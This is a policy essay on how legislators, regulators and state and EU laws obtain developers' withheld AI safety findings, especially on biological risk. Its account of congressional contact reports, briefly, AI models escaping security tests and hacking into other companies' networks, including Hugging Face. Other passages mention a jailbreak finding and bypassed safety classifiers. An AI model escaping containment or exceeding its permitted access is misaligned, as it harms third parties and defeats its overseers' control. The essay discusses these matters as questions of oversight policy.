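Congress has had a fair amount of contact with developers since late 2025, mostly when it suited the companies and mostly about cybersecurity. The main public exception is a hearing on AI and biology on 17 December 2025. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025), members asked about beneficial uses of AI, screening of DNA orders and early signs of misuse. None of the exchanges the committee selected for that account concerned a developer's unpublished test results. One witness, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told members in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025) that developers could voluntarily report their safety evaluations to CAISI but that no federal law required it.

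Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on their new cyber models in April 2026. A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement." OpenAI said it had held several briefings that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do. Developers can therefore already discuss secret material with Congress, at least where the staff have clearances, but nothing obliged the companies to include their most worrying results.

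Anthropic returned in May for a closed session with the committee, this time with a live demonstration of its Mythos model. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the committee's senior Democrat and both parties' leaders on its cybersecurity subcommittee missed it. One person who attended said members focused on keeping the American lead in computing power and also asked whether federal agencies were using Mythos. These are reasonable interests for legislators, but they don't address how many experts rated the model's biological abilities or whether any of those experts disagreed.

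In July OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken out of security tests and into other companies' networks. On 10 August House Democrats sent letters to both companies. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the one to Anthropic. The members asked how the companies had monitored their models and how the models had escaped. Greg Casar of Texas, who led the effort, also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold public hearings with the companies' chief executives under oath.

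The letters to the companies contained 23 questions and set a deadline of 24 August. Their weakness, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, was that members of the minority party can't convene a hearing or issue a subpoena. Either company could have ignored the deadline or answered only the easy questions without breaking any law.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican who chaired a subcommittee, was in a stronger position. On 10 September he opened an investigation into the July breach of Hugging Face, an AI company that OpenAI's system had hacked during a test. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and asked for a wide range of documents. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report on the breach. An outside team from METR and Redwood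 Research had also investigated, but its work was incomplete and limited in scope.

On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. The requests came from both parties, but the two senators made them separately. In ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had investigated extensively and had "published a detailed report." That doesn't answer Hawley's complaint, which was about what OpenAI had removed from that report. The company may have said more in private, but that wouldn't help the public judge the redactions.

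The first compulsory federal demands came from a regulator. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and it planned to make senior executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively." California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have subpoenaed any frontier developer.

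### What the threat of a subpoena achieved

Congress did put pressure on another part of the AI industry that autumn. ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that on 10 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he was prepared to subpoena the chipmaker's chief executive unless Huang responded by the next day to a request for a closed briefing. Within a week Huang had agreed to testify, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns* (2026). The inquiry was about possible national security risks, not biology, but it shows how quickly a private executive may cooperate when a committee chairman is willing to issue a subpoena.

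Huang testified under oath on 1 December, in a session that lasted nearly 12 hours and filled 253 pages of transcript. Mast and John Moolenaar, who chaired the select committee on China, released the transcript three days later, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) announced. Huang said "I do not recall" about once every five minutes, going by the count in NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He may really have forgotten, but an overseer checking a safety claim should still want the test records more than the chief executive's memory of them.

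The session also gives developers a good reason to worry about ordinary committees, which can force them to disclose a finding but may not be suitable places to keep it. The session was closed, but NPR reported that members shared much of the information with the press the same evening. That did the public some good in Huang's case. But if the testimony had described the step in a viral protocol where beginners usually fail, members might have publicized it before anyone had considered what was safe to release.

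### The objection in its correct form

Congress can compel a developer to produce a particular withheld finding, but it has no right to learn that the finding exists. This is a stronger objection than the claim that private firms are beyond Congress's power.

A subpoena has to describe what the committee wants. This would be easy for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic's system card mentions the expert ratings and the red-team exercises. A committee could ask for every rating, the graded transcripts and any internal dissent. Asking about the contractor chats that ran without biological filters for 11 months would have been much harder, because no committee had a reason to ask until someone outside the company knew about that failure. A broad request for "all records of safeguard failures" might have covered it, but broad requests tend to lead to long negotiations over scope, and the company's lawyers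 would make the first decision about what counted as a failure.

Reporting duties reduce this problem for the intelligence committees. An agency must tell them about a serious failure even if no member has asked. Agencies can break this rule, but officials who hide a failure know they are breaking it. A developer has no comparable federal duty to tell Congress about an alarming biology result. The executive branch issued an export-control directive in June 2026, and some states have passed laws, but neither gives Congress a standing right to be told.

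Subpoenas are also limited to evidence that already exists. Congress can obtain records and question witnesses, but it can't readily use a subpoena to make a company run a longer trial or test a model with its safeguards off. This limit matters most for safety claims, where the missing evidence may be a test that nobody ran. The intelligence committees can impose new requirements on an agency through the bills that authorize its spending, but to impose them on a private developer, Congress would usually have to pass a regulatory law.

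A committee can use its subpoena power only if enough of its members want to, or if its rules let the chair act alone. This has generally been easier in the House, where most committee chairs can issue subpoenas themselves. Many Senate committees require either a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. An alarmed minority can send letters, as Casar's group did, but can't force a company to answer. This seriously weakens an arrangement that is supposed to be credible because political rivals see the same evidence. On the intelligence committees, the minority gets the agencies' reports by law, even when the majority would rather not ask for them.

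### What changes in January 2027

The November 2026 elections will change who can issue subpoenas. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a running record of investigations that lawmakers have promised. Members who could only write letters in August will be in the majority. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so his inquiry into OpenAI will need a new sponsor or his successor's cooperation. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so House committees will have to start again.

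The record has a separate category for AI companies, but much of the recent activity falls outside it. All the entries for 23 November concern Nvidia, including promises by the leaders of the incoming majority to investigate. Several Republicans also wanted answers about Nvidia, so a bipartisan inquiry into a technology company is clearly possible. It is less certain that anyone will put the same effort into expert ratings from a virology exercise, which are less suited to television and take specialist staff to understand.

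The new Senate majority could use the 1978 law against a developer without the Justice Department having to prosecute. But the Senate alone could not create a standing duty to report, because that would take a statute, which the House would also have to pass and President Trump could veto. So from January, a determined committee will be able to demand the evidence behind a particular claim, but developers will still decide which findings Congress hears about first.

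## How governments get developers' findings by order, agreement or statute

A standing duty to report would take that choice away from developers, and the United States briefly had one. California and the European Union have since passed reporting laws, so lawmakers can create a right of access that binds private firms. But none of these rules sends developers' biology findings to a committee of legislators, and most let the developer decide what the public learns.

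### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from companies for national defense. Under the order, companies building the most powerful models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Until the government finished its own testing guidance, they had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop or use biological weapons.

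The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold almost no developer had passed at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

This was the closest the federal government has come to statutory access to withheld biology findings. The results went to the Commerce Department, not to Congress. The act also barred officials from publishing information that a company had asked them to keep confidential, unless the President decided that secrecy was against the interest of national defense. Congress had no comparable authority over publication.

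In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. President Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Critics had argued that Congress never meant the Defense Production Act to be used for this purpose, and no court had settled the question.

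The 2023 reporting duty came from an executive order, so a new president could end it alone. The intelligence agencies' duty to keep the committees informed has been in a statute since 1980, and no president can cancel it alone. The 2023 duty is therefore decent evidence that the government can require companies to report, and stronger evidence that it should not do so by executive order.

### A classified test for hacking

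Trump's own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, took a voluntary approach. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to create a review that works roughly like this:

- Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability.
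- The NSA's director decides whether a model scores highly enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
- A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-approval of models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that the order also doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models.

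The order never mentions biology. A model that did badly on the hacking tests would not become a covered frontier model, even if it were superb at virology. The Congressional Research Service suggests that participating companies might face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. Those questions could cover biology, but the order does not require developers to answer them.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs on Congress's behalf. She accepts a reason for classifying the tests, which is that an adversary who saw them could work out which attacks the government can detect. Intelligence agencies have traditionally used secrecy to protect their methods in the same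 way.

Congress may have more access here than the order suggests. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA and could argue that their right to be kept informed covers the results. Testing a company's product may not count as an intelligence activity, but the committees would still have a much better claim to a score from the NSA's hacking tests than to a biology score in a developer's files.

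The NSA's director also sets the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. The proposed remedy is to bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The same idea could work for biology, though the government would need to choose centers with virologists.

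### The framework nobody outside could read

The administration met its own deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that officials previewed the framework in August for a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

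In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release its framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not done so. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

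The secrecy covers the rules as well as the test results. Hiding a test question may be justified, but an attacker would seem to gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or which agency runs it. The intelligence committees work under published statutes and chamber rules, which outsiders can use to judge whether the committees have done their job, but nobody outside the preview could judge this framework that way.

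### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration showed that it could also compel a developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

Five Democratic senators gave a detailed public account in a letter sent to the administration on 3 August and released by Sen. Schiff's office (2026). The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. The department and the company then negotiated in private. On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a defined set of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the restrictions entirely.

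The department did not disclose the national security concern behind the directive. According to the senators, it was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, meaning a limited way to get past a model's safeguards. The public could not tell whether the finding justified a worldwide shutdown. It also could not tell whether the department lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had fixed the problem or because the problem had always been small.

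The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary." They wanted to know the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked about changes officials had requested informally while raising the possibility of a penalty. These questions are mostly about rules and reasons, and officials could largely answer them without describing the jailbreak.

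Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, signed the letter. He and others may have received classified briefings that it doesn't mention. Even so, a senior overseer was asking in writing for the policy behind a decision the executive branch had made seven weeks earlier. The senators all belonged to the opposition party, which had reasons to criticize the administration, but they accepted that it might have been responding to a real danger.

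The episode is strong evidence that the government has power over private developers. It is weaker evidence that the government can obtain their findings, because the directive restricted access to two models and did not demand any test results. The pressure may still have led to disclosure, since a company whose main products are switched off has a strong reason to show officials whatever might get them restored. The old Atomic Energy Commission had similar leverage through its permits, but companies knew in advance what a permit required.

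The comparison with intelligence oversight fits this case best. A government department held secret evidence, used it to justify a drastic action and told the public almost nothing. A bipartisan committee could have read the jailbreak finding and announced whether it supported the shutdown, without explaining how to repeat the jailbreak. The annex the senators requested would have given Congress the material to make that judgment, but not a procedure for announcing it.

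The Congressional Research Service describes the affected model as having advanced cyber capabilities, so the finding does not appear to have concerned biology. But the department could presumably try to use the same power after an alarming biology result, and Congress would again depend on officials to explain why it had done so.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release, but not for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI can test models on biology under such agreements.

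The center has published biology results before. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart issued joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which covered biology, including scores on questions about practical research tasks.

This openness depended on the administration, because no statute protects CAISI's right to publish. In an opinion piece strongly critical of the policy, Hickok writes that news emerged days after the June order that the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments. If the center found that a developer had badly understated a biological risk, its superiors could withhold the finding for reasons unrelated to safety.

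The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is also a government body that relies on developers' consent. It has done a good deal of work on biological safeguards. The public learned about one exercise from OpenAI, which described in September 2025 how the institute's testers had tried to get past the protections on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI had given the testers prototypes and versions with some protections removed, and they sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

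The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that people without expertise who had a model's help were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

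The report doesn't name the models behind those figures. This protects developers that cooperate and avoids telling attackers which product to use, but it also means readers can't use the report to check a particular company's claim. If Anthropic or OpenAI had published a doubtful result in the same month, the institute could have known it was doubtful without the public finding out.

British access might also depend on American policy. If the unpublished framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, as Conner thought possible, an American developer might not be able to give the institute an early model even if both wanted it tested.

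Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made a further promise on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The controls are meant to cover biosecurity and chemical threats, which makes the accord broader than the June order.

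But the auditor reports to the board committee, not to an agency or Congress, and the accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee may well catch a bad biology decision, but it would be odd to rely on it to tell the public, since directors have a duty to the company.

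### Three reporting laws

California, New York and the European Union have gone further and put reporting duties in statutes. All three cover biological weapons, among other risks.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
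| Government recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a code of practice |
| What the public gets | The developer's framework and a report on each model, plus combined state figures on incidents | The developer's framework and reports, plus an annual report from the new office | A summary from the developer, where needed to manage the risk |
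| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

### How California handles redactions

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "catastrophic risk." This includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon in a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The bill excludes information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

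When one of these companies releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact passages where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it redacts anything, it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction," as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

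For example, a notice might say, "We removed two paragraphs on the laboratory step where the model helped most, for public safety." An attacker would learn very little from this, but Congress would learn that the company had withheld a particular finding and that its stated reason was safety, not commercial secrecy. Under the retention rule, the company should still have the finding when a subpoena arrives.

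The rule has a large gap, however, because it covers only information that a developer removes from a document, and the law requires only summaries in the first place. A company that never puts its expert ratings or transcripts into the document has no redactions to explain. A developer that writes a long report and redacts it openly could therefore disclose more about its secrets than one that writes a short, vague report.

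California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general could sue a developer that announced its model offered no meaningful help with a biological weapon when its own files showed otherwise. Nothing in federal AI policy comes as close to checking a claim against the secret evidence, but the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect the claim.

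Developers give the state two kinds of information in confidence. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the law doesn't require them to have federal clearances. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the reports are exempt from public records requests.

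The word "may" means that the legislature has no right to receive the reports. The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain losses of control or thefts of a model that hurt people, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk. The 11 months in which Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractor chats would probably not qualify without evidence of harm. An alarming score on a virology test would not qualify either.

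Governments can also learn of findings from employees. If staff covered by the law have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, the developer can't stop them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority. They could reveal a finding that no report mentions, but only if someone is worried enough to come forward.

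### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Both states require developers to publish frameworks for managing frontier risks and to report safety incidents to state officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this approach "trust but verify," but officials can verify fairly little if they see mostly summaries.

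The laws still differ in places. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York exempts universities doing research and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. New York's shorter incident deadline should help officials respond to a biological emergency, but it doesn't help them learn about a finding that hasn't yet caused one.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier law with the same general emphasis on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Three large states have therefore decided that developers can tolerate some compulsory disclosure, and the largest developers had mostly been publishing safety frameworks already.

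### Fuller reports for European officials

EU officials can get more of the evidence. Under the AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts, without waiting for an incident.

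A code of practice from July 2025 details how developers can meet the act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way of meeting them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks that every signatory must assess.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale in the EU, or shortly afterwards in some cases. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office gets it without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken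 its safeguards.

Unlike a summary, the samples let officials check whether a "difficult" question was really difficult and whether the graders were too harsh. But if one transcript in a hundred contained a dangerous success, five random samples would miss it about 95% of the time. An official looking for such rare cases would have to use the Commission's power to ask for more samples.

This is the best existing example of statutory access to withheld biology findings, and it answers the main objection about private firms. American companies have agreed to send unredacted safety reports to a foreign regulator, backed by a law with substantial fines. But because there is an exception for national security law, the European copy might omit a biology result if the US government classified it.

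The act gives European officials much more freedom to read developers' findings than to disclose them. It requires them to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, and it doesn't require the AI Office to announce whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model's inclusion doesn't show whether it poses a biological risk. The act also doesn't create a cross-party group of legislators to read the reports. Europeans therefore have to trust that the office would act if it found a serious problem.

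### What a federal law could override

The American state laws may not last in their present form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Congress can pass a law that overrides a state statute (pre-emption), but an executive order can't do so on its own.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft appears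 to have become law by early December, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

Overriding the state rules without adding a federal reporting duty would remove California's requirement to explain redactions. Congress would then have to learn about biology results from system cards, leaks and voluntary briefings. A power to block unsafe models would also need a reporting duty to work well, because officials can't block a model over a dangerous finding they don't know about.

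## How commercial and agency interests affect what is withheld

Where the law lets developers decide what to disclose, their interests affect what the public learns. The third objection to the intelligence comparison is that companies have sales, investors and rivals to think about, so overseers who learned to distrust agencies may look for the wrong things. Companies' motives do differ from agencies', and they are hard to infer because a developer can gain by making its models look either safer or more dangerous than they are. A reviewer who reads the secret material can correct for much of this, but only if the reviewer can also tell the public why each piece of evidence is missing.

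### What agencies hide

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia and killed nine people. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused on national security grounds, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. In 2000 a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report, which contained a good deal about poor maintenance and little about the secret equipment. The families went back to court and lost, because the judges thought the Air Force could reasonably have worried about revealing how the aircraft worked.

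Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, later wrote that he had never seen any sign that publishing the papers harmed national security. He thought officials who classified documents mostly feared embarrassment. Caution probably causes even more unnecessary secrecy than fear of embarrassment does, because officials can lose their careers for releasing something harmful but rarely face consequences for classifying a harmless page.

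Agencies sometimes exaggerate too, since a bigger threat helps justify a bigger budget. In the late 1950s, the U.S. Air Force greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. But an agency doesn't sell what it assesses, and it doesn't lose customers to a rival if it reports bad news.

### Playing a danger down

A developer that decides its model has crossed a danger threshold has to add protections or delay the release. Protections cost money and block some legitimate customers, and a delay lets competitors get ahead. The simplest suspicion is therefore that developers will find reasons to conclude that their models haven't crossed the threshold.

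Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological weapons gives this suspicion some support. In February 2026, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" well-resourced groups trying to make such weapons. Anthropic judged in its Risk Report that month that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to these groups. By August, the company had changed the test to whether AI could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Constantin reported that Anthropic also acknowledged in August that its models might give these groups significant uplift, but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to conclude that they fell below the threshold.

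Anthropic did this in public, so anyone could compare the two reports. It may also have had a good reason, since "significantly help" could cover a fairly modest benefit. thezvi expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed it, whatever the wording. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions, but he wants them to make some real sacrifice before they loosen a rule, especially when a release is pending.

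### Playing a danger up

Other critics suspect the opposite. In 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the company had given no false-positive rates or comparison with existing security tools. She said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing independent experts from checking its claims. Marcus bet in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was probably not as bad as the company said. Another expert, Ajder, thought the claims looked substantial.

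That bet now looks wrong, since Constantin reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which looks for security flaws, found 10,000 critical ones in a month. Khlaaf's complaint about the missing comparisons was still fair at the time, because a claim can be true and lack the evidence others need to check it. Hacking claims are also easier to confirm later than biological ones, because software companies can examine the flaws, while nobody wants to make a biological weapon to confirm a claim about one.

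A developer might also exaggerate to influence regulation. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulation of their industry. LeCun had an interest as well, because Meta was giving away its models at the time and strict rules would have hurt it.

Anthropic's requests to lawmakers partly fit LeCun's reading. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) asked lawmakers to require developers to test for four kinds of risk, publish summaries of the results, and issue a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic already planned to publish risk reports every three to six months, so the rule would add little to its work and more to that of less open rivals. But the company also argued that compliance should not protect developers from liability under state law, and that states should keep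 full authority to legislate unless Congress passes a strong federal law. A company that only wanted rules that suited it would probably not have made those two arguments.

Investors may also read these reports. According to the Orlando broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report on people misusing Claude, which included the blocked biology research. A frightening report may worry investors about liability or persuade them that the product is powerful.

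Anthropic let at least one outsider, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, read the misuse report before release. Weber called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His description went further than Anthropic's, which had not asserted that the scientists intended harm. Weber may well be right, but the public can't tell whether he relied on evidence beyond the report or drew a stronger conclusion from it, and an attester would need to make that clear.

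### A warning to the Senate in 2023

Both suspicions apply to an early warning about AI and biology. On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that his company had spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether language models could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that people can't find through a search engine or in a textbook. Amodei testified that existing models could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He said that within two to three years, models might fill in all of them and let many more people carry out large attacks.

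That week, Anthropic published a short account of the study. The company disclosed that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing the model, but not which steps it had helped with, what the experts had asked it, or how they had judged its answers. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had briefed government officials, who found the results disquieting. As with the type H toxin, the public learned what officials thought from the party that was keeping the findings secret.

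Amodei also asked Congress for a system of testing and auditing for powerful models. People who believed him saw a responsible response to an alarming result, while skeptics saw a company describing a danger nobody could check and then recommending rules it was unusually well prepared to follow. Only the unpublished study could have settled the argument, but some of it would have been dangerous to release, since an attacker could use a list of the steps where models help.

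The two to three years he forecast ended in July 2026, and it is still hard to tell whether he was right. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer rule out the danger. The largest laboratory trial, run that summer, didn't find that models made a clear difference to beginners. Neither result shows whether models can now supply "all the missing pieces," because Anthropic never published what those pieces were. Two senators from different parties could have read the 2023 study and at least told the public whether the forecast followed from it.

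### How to read a silence

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the basic argument about what buyers should conclude when a seller stays silent. Suppose a developer's finding puts the risk from its model at 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely. The developer wants to look safe, can publish at no cost, and can't lie. If the public treated silence as an average risk of 2, a developer at level 1 would publish to look safer. The silent developers would then be at level 2 or 3, an average of 2.5, so a developer at level 2 would publish too. Only a developer at level 3 would stay silent, so in theory the public could work out the risk in every case, even without a law requiring publication.

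Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why it may not collapse. If the public knows that some sellers can't disclose anything, it can't treat every silence as an admission. In biology, the information hazard supplies the excuse. Suppose that half the findings at each level are truly too dangerous to publish, and that only the developer knows which ones. With twelve developers, four at each level, the result looks like this:

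| Risk level | Publish | Silent because the finding is dangerous | Silent by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Eight developers are silent, and their risk levels add up to 18, so the public should assume that a silent developer has the average level, 2.25. A level-2 developer that can publish still does, because 2 is lower than 2.25. A level-3 developer that could publish stays silent and looks safer than it is. As a result, level-1 developers whose findings are too dangerous to publish look much riskier than they are.

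Silence conceals more when legitimate reasons for withholding are more common. If only a tenth of findings were truly unpublishable, the public should assume a silent developer is at level 2.75. If nine-tenths were, the public should assume about 2.04, and a level-3 developer would look almost average. A developer with something to hide therefore benefits when withholding biology findings becomes normal across the industry, even if others do it for good reasons.

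Suppose a reviewer reads all eight unpublished findings and certifies the six that are dangerous. The two uncertified findings must then come from developers at risk level 3, so the public assigns those developers a 3 and they gain nothing by hiding their findings. The six certified developers average 2, which is better than the average of 2.25 for all eight. Developers with hazardous findings therefore have a reason to agree to a review. The reviewer doesn't have to reveal any biology or any developer's risk level.

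But two of the six certified developers are also at level 3, and the public now treats them as average. To distinguish these two from the other four, the reviewer has to say what the withheld evidence supports, as well as certify why it was withheld.

The example assumes that every developer wants to look safe. If developers gained more from looking dangerous, those at levels 2 and 3 would publish, those at level 1 would stay silent, and the public should read silence as a risk level of 1.75. People who don't know which motive is stronger can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The example also assumes that a developer knows its own risk level and that the public knows there is a finding to ask about, but neither was true in the most serious biology disclosure so far.

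### The correction of February's verdict

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would contribute to known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible." It based this partly on classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons. The company described how it tested the classifiers and vetted customers exempt from them. It didn't know that its contractors had been working without the classifiers since May 2025.

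The August Risk Report disclosed the gap, and Constantin's account explains how it happened. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. Around 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking a known weapon. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

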